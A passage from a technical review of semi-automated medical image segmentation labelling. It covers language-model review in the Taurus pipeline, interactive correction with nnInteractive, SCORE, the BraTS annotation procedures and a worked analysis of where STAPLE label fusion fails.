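The remaining errors were large. Some automated labels put the aorta on the spine, some drew an aneurysm at half its size, and some marked specks of calcium on scans that had none. For the last version, Hu and Sharma added a check for each of these errors. When a check finds one, the software prepares a possible fix and shows it to the language model on a question card.

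A card is a multiple-choice question with the options drawn on the scan. One card shows a slice through an aneurysm with three candidate outlines, A, B and C, which give volumes of 121, 114 and 113 millilitres. The language model answered B, and the software applied that outline. The model didn't have to notice that the aneurysm label was too small or draw a new edge. It could also reject the proposed fix.

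| Labels on the 38 held-out volumes | Median score, automated pass alone | Median score after review | Model cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taurus, first version | 0.32 | 0.41 | $0.20 |
| Taurus, second version | 0.62 | 0.70 | $0.75 |
| Taurus, last version | 0.65 | 0.81 | $1.22 |
| Free-form agent, Sonnet 5.5 | none | 0.68 | $0.18 |
| Free-form agent, Opus 5.5 | none | 0.80 | $2.71 |

The free-form agents have no separate review, so their score is that of the finished label. With the cards, the language model changed 29 of the 38 labels, improving 24 scores and lowering 5. The median gain per volume was only 0.025, so most of the rise from 0.65 to 0.81 came from large repairs on a minority of volumes. The last version of Taurus practically tied with the free-form Opus agent, scoring higher on 20 volumes and lower on 18. Taurus took 6.4 minutes per case, compared with 16.1 for the Opus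 agent. The costs cover only the use of the language model, not the considerable work of building Taurus.

The tie is weaker evidence than a held-out test would normally provide, because Hu and Sharma designed the last version after seeing the results on these same 38 volumes and reading the records of the free-form agent's work on them. They tuned the checks on other cases and ran the finished version on the held-out ones only once, but they already knew which errors to look for. Each card also told the language model how its answer would affect the scored categories, which no clinic could do. For example, on one dataset, a few stray calcium voxels on a calcium-free scan halve the score, and one card addressed that case. Hu and Sharma acknowledge that the result shows what such guidance can achieve, not how well the design would work on new data.

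The cards work only if the software finds the error and has a better outline to offer. On two scans where the blood vessels didn't show up clearly, the automated pass left an almost empty label, and every version of Taurus scored below 0.04. The Sonnet agent, which worked directly from the scan, did far better on that dataset. The reviewer is also limited to the prepared outlines, so if the true volume in the example had been 140 millilitres, none of the three options would have been close.

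### How well the "needs a human" flag works

If a person checks only the cases that the language model marks "issue", that flag has to separate bad labels from good ones. Hu and Sharma counted a label as failed if its score was in the lowest quarter for its dataset. They measured how well the flag picked out failed labels using AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for separation no better than chance.

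The language model's flag had an AUROC of 0.82 and 0.85 on two of the datasets but between 0.50 and 0.63 on the other four. It worked on gross failures. In MosMedData, a set of 98 scans from Moscow, the patient's orientation was recorded wrongly in 17 files, so the automated pass drew the aorta on the spine. The language model flagged all 17. It was much worse at noticing an outline that was in the right place but the wrong size. The verdicts were also inconsistent, with a kappa statistic for agreement of only 0.34 when the same model reviewed a case twice and 0.06 between different models. Defining failure as the lowest quarter may slightly understate the flag's accuracy, because on an easy dataset some of those labels could be acceptable. Even so, a person who checked only the flagged cases would miss most of the subtler errors.

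Hu and Sharma also trained new segmentation networks on the first version's labels and scored them against human labels on volumes not used in training. One set contains close-up scans of aneurysms that Siriapisith and colleagues had outlined.

| Labels used for training | Score on the Siriapisith set | Score on MosMedData |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.975 | 0.804 |
| Automated pass alone | 0.583 | 0.507 |
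| Automated pass, without the flagged cases | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| Automated pass, then review | 0.699 | 0.522 |

In the Siriapisith set, the usual fault was an outline that was too small. The language model did not flag bad outlines reliably, but it had a command that could enlarge them and could repair many, so repairs helped. Dropping the flagged cases removed 74 of the 130 training scans and made the result slightly worse. In MosMedData, 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation. The language model could recognise these errors, but no editing command could fix them, and review hardly changed the score. Leaving out the flagged cases raised it, although the gain was concentrated in a few test patients.

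All of these networks performed much worse than those trained on human labels. Hu and Sharma have not yet trained any on labels from the second or last version, which may be better. No expert has reviewed the labels, and some of the human references are also faulty. When Hu and Sharma audited 26 cases, they found references that marked flowing blood as clot and others that left 2 to 4 cm of the aorta unlabelled near the heart. A Taurus label that corrected such a fault would have scored lower because it differed from the reference.

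## nnInteractive: corrections given as clicks and scribbles

Taurus limits its reviewer to outlines that the software has already prepared. Interactive segmentation gives reviewers more freedom by letting them mark a mistake and have the network redraw the outline. The mark, called a prompt, is positive if the spot belongs to the structure and negative if it doesn't.

### Painting voxels by hand

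With a brush and eraser, the annotator sets the label of every voxel she touches, and the rest of the mask stays as it was. Her changes are final, but if an automatic outline is wrong on 15 slices of a scan, she has to repair all 15.

Some tools reduce this work. Annotators who draw by hand often outline every third slice or so and let the planning software fill in, or interpolate, the slices between. They can't do this with an automatic outline, because it already covers every slice. *Nth Slice Eraser* (Karnwal, Chau and colleagues, 2024) describes a script that clears the outline from some slices, for example two out of every three. The annotator corrects the outlines that remain, and the software interpolates the rest. Karnwal and colleagues did not measure how much time this saves.

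In *RootPainter3D* (Smith, Petersen and colleagues, 2021), a network drew the heart on a chest CT, and a physician painted over the voxels it had got wrong. These corrections replaced the network's labels. The network then trained only on the painted voxels, whereas TotalSegmentator's training treated a voxel as correct even if nobody had looked at it.

After about 110 hearts, correcting took the physician less time than drawing by hand. The last ten of the 933 scans took about 2 minutes each, compared with 7 by hand. The corrected outlines stayed close to the network's drafts, with a Dice score of 0.991, but scored only 0.952 against outlines the same physician had drawn by hand on the same scans. Anchoring on the drafts could explain this difference, but so could the interpolation the physician used when drawing by hand.

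### How nnInteractive turns a mark into a mask

*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to outline almost any structure in a 3D scan from a few marks. The user can place a point, a scribble, a box or a lasso (a loose loop around the structure) on one slice, and the network returns a mask for the whole volume. The network does not receive the structure's name, so the user's marks alone determine whether it outlines a liver, a liver with its tumour, or only the tumour.

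A correction works like this:

1. The software takes a block of the scan around the mark, normally 192 voxels along each side.
2. It stacks the block with the latest mask and six further layers that hold the user's marks. Points have one layer for positive marks and one for negative marks, scribbles have another pair, and boxes and lassos share the third.
3. The new mark enters at full strength, and the software multiplies the strength of every earlier mark by 0.9. After ten more marks, the first one has about a third of its original strength.
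4. The network computes from all these layers whether each voxel belongs to the structure. The result is a complete new mask for the block.
5. If the structure runs past the edge of the block, the software zooms out in steps of 1.5, up to a factor of four, then sharpens the result at full resolution.

A small tumour takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and a liver usually takes about one second. The old mask is only one of the inputs, so the network can change any voxel in the block, including those far from the correction.

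### Training with simulated users

Training involved about 30 million examples, far too many for people to mark, so a program simulated the user. It compared the network's mask with the correct one, found the connected regions that were wrong, and picked one at random, favouring large ones. It placed a negative mark if the network had wrongly included the region and a positive mark if the network had missed it. The network then redrew its mask, and the program either marked another error or moved on to a new example.

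The chance of a further mark rose steadily from 30% at the start of training to 75%. Even at 75%, examples averaged four rounds and only about 6% went beyond ten, so long sessions of small repairs were rare in training.

Isensee and colleagues varied the simulated marks to resemble human ones. Scribbles ran through the middle of an error, along its edge or between two random points, and the program bent them at random. Some simulated users changed tools at every step, some kept one tool for several steps, and some never switched. The training data contained 64,518 scans with 717,148 labelled objects. A fifth of the examples used regions that two general-purpose image models, SAM and SAM 2, had outlined automatically.

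A simulated user has the exact locations of the errors, so its marks are almost always right, and the network learns to follow them. However, the training score depends on the whole block, so it hardly changes if the network ignores a few voxels under a scribble.

Tests with simulated users also give more favourable results than real use. *UniPro* (2026) measures success by the number of clicks a "robot user" needs to bring the mask to a target Dice score, up to a limit of 100. A clinician has no correct mask to compare with, so she has to find the errors herself and judge when to stop.

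### Accuracy after one, five and ten marks

In *MISeg-Agent* (2026), people placed points on 120 CT cases based on their own assessment of each case. In *SAMI3D-DW* (2026), Gong, Su and colleagues compared nnInteractive with their own newer model, using simulated users on 4,326 CT and MRI cases covering 107 kinds of anatomy and disease.

| Model and test | Who placed the points | Dice, 1 point | Dice, 5 points | Dice, 10 points |
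|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnInteractive, *MISeg-Agent* cases | people | 0.689 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| nnInteractive, Gong and colleagues' cases | simulated users | 0.532 | 0.750 | not reported |
| SAMI3D-DW, Gong and colleagues' cases | simulated users | 0.576 | 0.777 | not reported |

The cases differ, so the table doesn't show that people place better points than programs do. In both tests, most of the benefit came early. In *MISeg-Agent*, the second five points added only 0.016.

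Points were the least effective kind of mark. Over a series of simulated corrections, Isensee and colleagues found an average Dice of about 0.72 with points and 0.83 with lassos. They also tested scribbles that experts had drawn on heart MRI scans. nnInteractive scored 0.873 with a scribble on every slice and 0.843 with scribbles on only three slices.

Isensee and colleagues ran a small study with doctors. A radiologist outlined 12 tumours with nnInteractive, while a resident and a specialist in radiation oncology outlined the same tumours by hand. Each tumour took an average of 179 seconds with the software and 635 by hand. The median Dice between the two hand-drawn sets was 0.842. The software-assisted outlines scored 0.853 against the resident's and 0.794 against the specialist's. The researchers found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the tool performs at expert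 level. However, a test on 12 tumours could easily miss a real difference, and the lower score was against the more experienced doctor.

Newer work includes *BrainIAC* (2026), a tool for brain lesions that, unlike nnInteractive, adjusts its own network after each click. *Domain-Specialized Interactive Segmentation Framework for Meningioma Radiotherapy Planning* (2025) presents a model for one type of brain tumour that clearly beat nnInteractive when both were given lassos as input.

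In *nnInteractive Agent*, Isensee, Harsy and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose AI agents do the user's job. An agent receives a request in plain language, places scribbles, looks at the result and corrects it. Across 51 structures in 14 images, Claude Code reached a mean Dice score of 0.81 and Codex reached 0.84. When a user asked for every rib, most of the first masks stopped short of the spine, as TotalSegmentator's do. The agent noticed this when it reviewed the masks and extended them, but it then had to rebuild three that had spilled into the spine. Segmenting the 24 ribs took 223 marks and just under 11 minutes.

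### A liver outline that leaks into the stomach

In an invented example, a patient's liver measures 1,500 ml. An annotator draws a positive scribble through it, and the network returns a mask of 1,600 ml, of which 1,470 ml is liver and 130 ml is the neighbouring stomach. The Dice score is 0.95.

She draws a negative scribble through the leak on one slice, about 4 cm long and covering roughly 0.2 ml. The network redraws the mask, removing 120 ml of stomach from it, mostly on slices she hasn't marked. With an eraser, she would have had to work through those slices herself.

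The new mask has also lost 25 ml from the tip of the liver's left lobe, which lies against the stomach and looks similar to it on this scan. She didn't ask for this change, and the tip isn't on the slice in front of her. The Dice score still rose to 0.98, so a study that reports only Dice would count the correction as a success. She could put a positive scribble on the tip, but the next redraw might bring back some of the stomach.

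The *nnInteractive Agent* paper gives a real example of this kind of leak. On an MRI scan, a first scribble through the brainstem gave a mask that also covered much of the cerebellum behind it, with a Dice of 0.28. One negative scribble through the cerebellum raised the Dice to 0.80.

*Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool* (Scharn, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how a scribble changes the outline away from where it is drawn. It tested a smaller network of the same type, which redraws the outlines of throat tumours on CT and PET scans. Six students each placed one scribble on the same slice, starting from the same automatic outline.

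For one patient, the outline was too large, and a negative scribble raised the Dice score from 0.73 to about 0.86 for all six students. Within five slices of the scribble, the score rose by only about 0.03, so much of the gain came from further away. Beyond those five slices, the masks before and after the scribble had a Dice overlap of only 0.71.

For another patient, the outline had missed a piece of tumour next to an air cavity, and the students marked it with a positive scribble to have it added. The network added the piece but also removed tumour that it had outlined correctly, and the score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. All six students got almost exactly the same result.

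These distant changes came mainly from the first few scribbles. In longer sessions, later marks changed the part of the mask far from the scribble by at most about 0.02. An annotator should therefore look through the whole scan after the first marks, even if she has corrected only one slice.

### Which tools lock the voxels a person has set

nnInteractive usually follows a mark, but Isensee and colleagues describe no rule that forces it to. A voxel under a negative scribble can remain in the mask. A correction could also have no effect for a more mundane reason. According to MIC-DKFZ's *Python backend for nnInteractive* (2025), the software's official code page, a release in August 2025 fixed a bug that could leave the mask unchanged after a minor correction to a large structure.

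Another Delft master's thesis, *Bridging Train–Test Domain Shift with Simulated Scribbles for Interactive Segmentation Refinement* (Tulling, 2026), uses a partial safeguard. Before the network runs, the software adds the voxels under positive scribbles to the old mask and removes those under negative scribbles. The network therefore starts from a mask that matches the scribbles, but it can still change those voxels.

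| Tool | Voxels the person marked | Other voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Brush and eraser | Locked | Stay as they were |
| RootPainter3D | Locked | Keep the network's prediction |
| Tulling's network | Correct in the input, free in the output | Can change |
| nnInteractive | The network usually follows the mark | Can change |

Software could lock the marked voxels by applying Tulling's rule to the network's output as well. This would do little good if the network still got the surrounding area wrong. In the liver example, a locked scribble would remove only a thin strip of the stomach mislabeled as liver. A lock would also preserve any misplaced strokes.

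Protecting whole structures may be more useful. The agent version of nnInteractive keeps a map of finished structures and reports a leak if a new mask overlaps one of them, unless the agent has asked for those voxels. If the stomach had been finished first, the software would have reported the liver mask leaking into it.

### Simulated clicks in training, human scribbles in use

Tulling mainly asked whether a network performs worse when it trains on simulated points but users give it scribbles. He trained the same network in three ways. The first used a few random points inside each error, as in earlier work. The second used scribbles that a program drew on either side of the true edge and distorted to look hand-drawn. The third used enough points to cover as many voxels as the scribbles did.

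Three people then scribbled corrections on automatic outlines of 20 parotid glands, the salivary glands in front of the ears. Each person marked the five slices of each gland that had the most errors.

| Marks used in training | Median Dice, whole gland | Median Dice, around the marked slices |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic outline, no correction | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Few points | 0.892 | 0.806 |
| As many point voxels as scribble voxels | 0.887 | 0.824 |
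| Scribbles | 0.893 | 0.827 |

Training on scribbles helped, but adding more points gave most of the same benefit around the marked slices. The difference between 0.824 and 0.827 was statistically significant but would hardly matter in practice. The amount of marking in training apparently matters more than its shape, at least for this organ. After some large deletions, the network left disconnected islands because a single scribble did not reach the whole error.

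nnInteractive already trains on simulated scribbles, so this mismatch should affect it less. Careless marks are another matter. *On The Robustness of Foundational 3D Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026) compared it with SAM-Med3D, an older model, on abdominal organs. With accurate marks, nnInteractive was much better on every organ, but its results were less stable when the marks were imprecise.

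### SCORE: repairing masks from quality scores

A person can also give feedback without marking any location. In *Resource-Efficient Automatic Refinement of Segmentations via Weak Supervision from Light Feedback*, de Langlais, Billot and colleagues (2025) trained SCORE to improve TotalSegmentator's masks of the humerus, the upper arm bone. For each region of the bone, a person scored the mask from 0 (unusable) to 5 (excellent) and recorded whether it was too small, too large or both.

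Training uses these answers to adjust the edge of the mask. It rewards the network for adding voxels in a thin band around the edge if a region is too small, especially where the CT brightness suggests bone, and for removing them if the region is too large. The strength of this reward is (5 − score)/5, so a region with a score of 2 gets 0.6 and a perfect one gets none. Another term penalises changes to the interior of the mask. Without this term, the Dice score fell from 0.962 to 0.546.

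| Method, on five complete humerus scans | Dice | Person's time per scan |
|---|---|---|
| TotalSegmentator, uncorrected | 0.924 | none |
| SCORE | 0.962 | none in use, 4 minutes per training scan |
| Correction by hand | 0.979 | 90 minutes |
| nnInteractive | 0.986 | 25 minutes |

Scoring the 31 training scans took about two hours, whereas correcting them by hand would have taken more than 46. SCORE then repairs a new scan in five seconds without input from a person. The method assumes that the draft is wrong only near its edge. A 130 ml leak into the stomach would break that assumption, and a score of 1 for "too large" wouldn't show the network which part to remove.

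### What fewer strokes leave to the machine

In the liver example, the annotator's negative scribble touched 0.2 ml and changed 145 ml. The network determined more than 99% of the correction, and the annotator could only approve it or try again. Leaving this much to the network works well where the scan shows a clear edge. On the humerus, where bone stands out from the surrounding tissue, nnInteractive was faster and slightly more accurate than correction by hand.

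In Scharn's longer experiment, participants corrected six complete throat tumours, once using only scribbles and once using only a brush. They could see the correct outline while they worked, so the experiment tested the tools rather than the participants' judgement. Scribbles achieved 27% of their total improvement in the first twentieth of the session, compared with 6% for the brush. But the final Dice score was higher with the brush (0.948) than with scribbles (0.930), because late scribbles sometimes damaged parts that were already correct, often at the ends of the tumour or beside an air cavity.

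The obvious compromise is to start with scribbles and switch to a brush only at the end, because another scribble after the brushwork could make the network redraw what the person has painted.

The network has little information for drawing some outlines, even after corrections. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) separates the tumour visible on a scan from the clinical target volume, which also includes tissue where doctors suspect cancer cells they can't see. Scribbles suit the visible tumour, but the edge of the clinical target depends on treatment guidelines and the doctor's reasoning, which a mark on the image can't convey.

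## Brain tumour scans: merging several automatic outlines before experts edit them

An nnInteractive user corrects an outline drawn by a single network. Developers can also merge outlines from several networks before a person corrects the result. The Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), an annual competition for software that outlines brain tumours on MRI, has done this for thousands of scans. The organisers publish labelled scans for training, then score each team's software on hidden scans.

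BraTS grew from 50 cases in 2012 to 2,040 in 2021, according to Baid, Ghodasara and colleagues (2021), in *The RSNA-ASNR-MICCAI BraTS 2021 Benchmark on Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiogenomic Classification*. Clinical experts outlined the tumours by hand in 2012 and 2013. From 2014 to 2016, the organisers created the reference standard by fusing the output of algorithms that had ranked highly in those first two years. Neuroradiologists then revised the data for the 2017 edition.

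### How the 2021 edition labelled its scans

Each case consists of four MRI images of the same brain, taken with different settings. A written protocol divides the tumour into three regions. The enhancing tumour takes up an injected contrast agent and looks bright on one of the images. The necrotic core is dead tissue, which looks dark on the same image. The third region is the swollen or invaded tissue around them, which is bright on a type of image called FLAIR.

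The labels came about in four steps:

1. Three networks (DeepMedic, DeepScan and nnU-Net) each outlined the regions. All three had trained on the BraTS 2020 dataset.
2. A program merged their outlines using STAPLE, a statistical method of label fusion.
3. A volunteer neuroradiology expert opened the four images with the merged outline and corrected it by hand.
4. Two senior neuroradiologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, reviewed the result. They either approved it or sent it back to the volunteer, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

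Only one volunteer edited each case, so the organisers could not measure how much two editors would have differed.

The organisers fused the outlines partly to remove errors that only one network makes, but errors that all three share remain in the draft, and the volunteer or the approvers have to notice them. Baid and colleagues list several mistakes that were common in automatic outlines in earlier editions. For example, networks labelled blood vessels inside the swelling as enhancing tumour, and mistook the choroid plexus, the tissue that produces the brain's fluid, for swelling.

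The volunteer also couldn't see where the networks had disagreed, because a patch that two networks marked looks the same on a merged BraTS outline as one that all three marked. In AbdomenAtlas, the radiologists had a map of the doubtful areas.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 edition kept the written protocol and the approval step but made the automatic draft optional for gliomas, the type of tumour in the 2021 edition. Under BraTS's 2025 design document, annotators may draw everything by hand or correct an automatic outline, using any software they prefer. A neuroradiologist on the organising committee then approves the result or returns it. The instructions also address some known errors. For example, annotators must not label blood vessels as enhancing tumour, nor the thin bright lines that treatment often leaves along the edge of a surgical cavity.

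The procedure for brain metastases, which are tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body, is longer. Maleki, Amiruddin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the MICCAI Brain Tumor Segmentation*, describe five steps:

1. Versions of nnU-Net that had trained on different collections of scans outline the regions, and software fuses the results.
2. Medical students and neuroradiologists correct the drafts. A group of 52 neuroradiologists reviews the students' work and returns incomplete cases.
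3. A quality check removes voxels outside the brain and stray voxels that belong to no tumour.
4. Another neuroradiologist reviews the case.
5. A senior neuroradiologist goes through all the cases and finalises them.

The organisers used STAPLE to merge the outlines of the swelling. For the enhancing tumour, they used a minority vote, which can include a voxel even if fewer than half of the networks marked it, so that the draft would not lose small metastases. This makes sense for a draft that a person will edit, because an editor can delete a false spot in seconds but has to find a missing tumour unaided.

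In the metastasis dataset, 950 of the 1,778 cases did not go through these steps. These cases came from the University of California, San Diego, and one neuroradiologist annotated them.

The 2026 edition is smaller. According to BrainWorks, the workshop that hosts it, its three segmentation challenges cover metastases, children's tumours and software that must work across tumour types. The metastasis challenge reuses the 2025 training scans, so the five steps above, and the exception for San Diego, apply to its labels too. *Brain Metastases Segmentation for BraTS 2026 Task 1* (2026) counts 1,296 cases with expert labels and 200 without. It also reports that two cases contained label values that the protocol doesn't define, so a few technical faults survived review. For the challenge across tumour types, *Generalizable Brain Tumor Segmentation with Self-Training and Tumor-Aware Deformations*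 (2026) lists 1,351 scans labelled under the standard protocol and 1,138 unlabelled ones.

A related competition also paired annotators with approvers. *The Federated Tumor Segmentation and Classification (FeTS++) Challenge* (Tang et al., 2026) describes 60 volunteer neuroradiologists who outlined gliomas by hand or from a draft, and two approvers, each with more than 13 years of experience. For scans from sub-Saharan Africa, local radiologists and trainees refined the outlines before a BraTS neuroradiologist gave final approval.

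### Majority voting and STAPLE

A majority vote gives each source the same weight, so two careless readers can outvote a careful one.

Warfield, Zou and Wells published STAPLE in 2004 to give better sources more weight. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which sources are better, because that would require the correct mask. STAPLE therefore estimates the mask and the quality of the sources together. It describes each source by two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true tumour voxels that the source marks, and specificity is the share of healthy voxels that it leaves unmarked. The calculation alternates between two steps:

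1. Given a sensitivity and specificity for every source, it computes the probability that each voxel is tumour.
2. Given those probabilities, it recalculates the sensitivities and specificities. A source's new sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities of the voxels it marked, divided by the sum of the probabilities of all voxels. Specificity works the same way, with the probability of being healthy and the voxels left unmarked.

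The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The final mask normally contains every voxel with a probability of at least 0.5.

Renjie He (2026), in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?*, derives the formula for the first step. In it, π is the prior, the probability that a voxel is tumour before anyone has looked at it. The original version of STAPLE sets π to the average share of voxels that the sources marked. For each voxel:

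A = π × (for each source: its sensitivity if it marked the voxel, or 1 − sensitivity if it didn't)

B = (1 − π) × (for each source: 1 − specificity if it marked the voxel, or its specificity if it didn't)

Probability of tumour = A / (A + B)

The terms in each line are multiplied together. A is the probability that the voxel is tumour and the sources gave the answers they did. B is the probability that the voxel is healthy and the sources gave those same answers.

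### Two disputed voxels

In both of these invented examples, one source marks a voxel as tumour, two others don't, and the prior is 0.3. A majority vote would leave the voxel out both times.

In the first case, the reader that marks the voxel is very reliable, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. The other two readers each have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9.

A = 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0257

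B = 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0057

The probability of tumour is 0.0257 / 0.0314, or 0.82, so STAPLE labels the voxel as tumour even though most of the readers did not. The reliable reader almost never marks healthy tissue, whereas the other two miss 30% of tumour voxels, so their leaving a voxel unmarked is only weak evidence that it is healthy.

In the second example, a doctor with an estimated sensitivity of 0.7 and specificity of 0.9 marks the voxel, but two networks, each with an estimated sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.98, don't.

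A = 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0021

B = 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0672

The probability is 0.0021 / 0.0693, or 0.03. STAPLE overrules the doctor and is almost certain about it.

The cut-off also affects which voxels stay in the mask. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used a threshold of 0.95, the default in its software, instead of 0.5. At 0.95, the voxel in the first example would have been excluded too.

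### Why the doctor may have been right

The formula multiplies the sources' terms together, which is correct only if their errors are independent, meaning that one network's mistake on a given voxel doesn't make the other's more likely. Two networks trained on the same labels don't meet this condition. If those labels leave out a certain kind of tumour edge, both networks will probably leave it out. The second network's output then adds little to the first's, but the formula still counts it as independent evidence.

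If the two networks were exact copies, they should count as one. The probability in the second example would then be 0.23, not 0.03. The result would still go against the doctor, but with far less certainty.

The ratings can also be wrong, because STAPLE estimates them from the same outlines it merges. Suppose a region has 1,000 voxels, of which 300 are tumour. The doctor marks exactly those 300, while both networks mark the same 210 of them. If the calculation starts from the majority's mask, it treats the 210 as the whole tumour and counts the doctor's other 90 voxels as false alarms.

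| | Doctor | Each network |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| True specificity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity according to STAPLE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Specificity according to STAPLE | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The next round only confirms these ratings, because two apparently perfect networks both label the 90 voxels healthy. The doctor therefore ends up with the worst rating despite making no mistakes.

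The starting point alone doesn't explain this. If two independent networks each missed 30% of the tumour, they would both miss about 9% of its voxels, or 27 out of 300. Here they both missed the same 90. If the networks are assumed to be independent, that much overlap is so unlikely that the data fit better with a doctor who marked 90 healthy voxels by mistake.

BraTS avoids this failure because it fuses only the networks' outlines and doctors make the final edits. The problem arises when a project puts doctors and networks into the same vote, or uses fused automatic outlines as the reference standard. In *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients*, researchers used STAPLE to merge automatic outlines into a "virtual ground truth" for the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and compared six programs with it. They inspected the merged masks but edited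 none of them. In a comparison like this, a program that correctly outlines something the others miss can score lower for it.

Agreement between automatic outlines is good evidence when their sources differ. Giebeler and colleagues justified their consensus of six chest CT models by arguing that a mask is more likely to be right when several independent models agree on it. However, most of those models shared training data from TotalSegmentator. *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters* had a better case for fusion because it combined automatic outlines of the heart's left ventricle from several different methods, and it obtained better estimates of heart function. Different methods can still make the same mistake if the edge is hard to see on the image.

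### Other weaknesses of STAPLE

STAPLE has another problem besides correlated sources. Van Leemput and Sabuncu showed mathematically in 2014 that, with many sources, it does little more than keep every voxel marked by more than a certain share of them. In He's simulations, this already happened with seven readers, and STAPLE's mask had a Dice score above 0.99 against one made with such a cut-off. The cut-off fell as low as about a third of the readers, so STAPLE included more voxels than a majority vote would, without really taking the readers' reliability into account.

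With few sources, STAPLE can settle on a poor answer that depends on its starting point. Van Leemput and Sabuncu found that it missed the best solution in 55% of cases with five readers of brain MRI. In the simulations, 95% of random starting points led to an inferior solution. Software normally starts with high ratings for every source rather than random ones, so the 95% figure may overstate the risk in practice.

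Small structures do worst. Every source leaves the large areas of obviously healthy tissue unmarked, so every source's specificity comes out close to 1, and one stray mark then counts as strong evidence of tumour. For a reader with a sensitivity of 0.7, a mark multiplies the odds of tumour by 7 if the specificity is 0.9 and by 700 if it is 0.999. The simulations measured the effect as the target shrank:

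| Share of the image that is target | Dice, majority vote | Dice, STAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| 0.5% | 0.556 | 0.046 |

A brain has a volume of more than a litre, so a 5 ml tumour takes up less than 0.5% of it. STAPLE failed on artificial images with simulated readers, and it may not fail so badly on real scans. Leaving out the voxels on which all sources agree before running STAPLE partly fixes the problem. One researcher recommends a majority vote as the default for up to ten readers, especially for small structures.

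That advice suits a final label better than a draft. A majority vote would delete a small metastasis that only one network had found, so the organisers of the BraTS metastasis challenge, who include Van Leemput, chose a minority vote for the enhancing tumour. Their use of STAPLE for the swelling, which usually covers a larger area, is easier to defend.

### Giving the doctor more weight

The most direct remedy is to stop STAPLE from estimating the doctor's rating freely. A version that Commowick and Warfield published in 2010 lets the organisers state beforehand how reliable they believe each source to be, which in effect adds imaginary voxels to the calculation. In the example with 1,000 voxels, STAPLE gave the doctor a specificity of 700/790, or 0.89. If the organisers add 100,000 imaginary healthy voxels, of which the doctor classified 99,500 correctly, the specificity becomes 100,200/100,790,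 or 0.99. The real voxels can then hardly change the rating, because the imaginary ones far outnumber them.

A higher rating may still not be enough. The table shows the probability of tumour at the voxel that the doctor marked and the two networks didn't, under different ways of handling the labels.

| Doctor's sensitivity and specificity | Two networks count as two sources | Two networks count as one source |
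|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.9, as estimated | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 and 0.99, fixed by the organisers | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Even a doctor whose sensitivity is fixed at 0.95 and specificity at 0.99 is outvoted by two networks that are counted separately. Her specificity would have to be above about 0.996 for her label to win. Correcting both her rating and the double counting of the networks changes the outcome. The organisers must also judge the doctor's accuracy correctly, because a fixed high weight would let her mistakes through as well.

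### Fusing people and machines separately

Another remedy is to merge outlines from different kinds of source separately. The crowdsourced radiotherapy dataset includes two merged masks for each structure alongside the individual outlines, one made by running STAPLE on all the expert outlines and the other by running it on all the non-expert ones. This kept a large crowd of non-experts from outweighing a few specialists.

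The same separation would work for manual and automatic labels. A project could merge the doctors' outlines into one mask and the networks' into another, then compare the two. Adding a tenth network trained on the same labels would not change the doctors' mask. Where the masks differ, the project could send those places to an adjudicator, or to several blinded readers who vote, as some pathology projects do. This takes more expert time than a formula, but only for the disputed places.

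The separation doesn't help if the doctors made their outlines by correcting the networks' drafts. The two masks would then agree partly because one came from the other, and an editor may stay too close to a fused outline, as with any other draft.

### Keeping every reader's mask

A project can also leave the labels unmerged. The BraTS design document for the 2025 glioma challenge calls for two separate teams of annotators and approvers to label test cases, and lists the method for merging their masks as "No Aggregation". The organisers can then compare how much a program's masks differ from the experts' with how much the experts' masks differ from each other, which they could not do with only a merged mask.

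The metastasis challenge went furthest, with eight masks for each of its 75 test cases. Two neuroradiologists, each working with a medical student or trainee, outlined the tumours four times. They drew the outlines from scratch twice, then corrected nnU-Net's draft twice, waiting seven days between rounds so that they would forget the images (Amiruddin, Yordanov and colleagues, 2025, *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology*).

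With these masks, researchers can separate three kinds of difference that most datasets mix together. Two hand-drawn masks by the same neuroradiologist show how consistent she is, and hand-drawn masks by both neuroradiologists show how much experts differ. If the two experts' corrected drafts are much closer to each other than their hand-drawn masks are, the draft has made their outlines more alike. It could have helped both see the tumour's true edge, or both could have left the same mistakes uncorrected.

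The order of the rounds makes the last comparison harder to interpret. The neuroradiologists always drew by hand first, so the machine's draft could not influence their unaided outlines. But they had already outlined each case twice before seeing the draft, so they may have checked it more carefully than someone seeing the scan for the first time.

The work also takes a lot of time. Across all the tumour types, 14 pairs produced 1,200 masks, and Amiruddin and colleagues report an average of about 1,323 hours per pair. That would be more than 15 hours per mask, which seems too high for drawing alone, so the total may include training and meetings or may be an error. Either way, few projects could produce eight masks per scan for more than a small test set.

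## Mitotic figures: the machine finds missed cells and blinded pathologists vote

Labelling a single cell takes far less work than outlining a tumour, so pathology projects can ask several people to label the same cell. Many of these projects concern mitotic figures, which are dividing cells counted to judge how aggressive a tumour is. Pathologists count them in the area where they seem densest, usually about 2 mm², on a slide stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard purple and pink dyes. A wrong count can lead to treatment that is too harsh or too weak.

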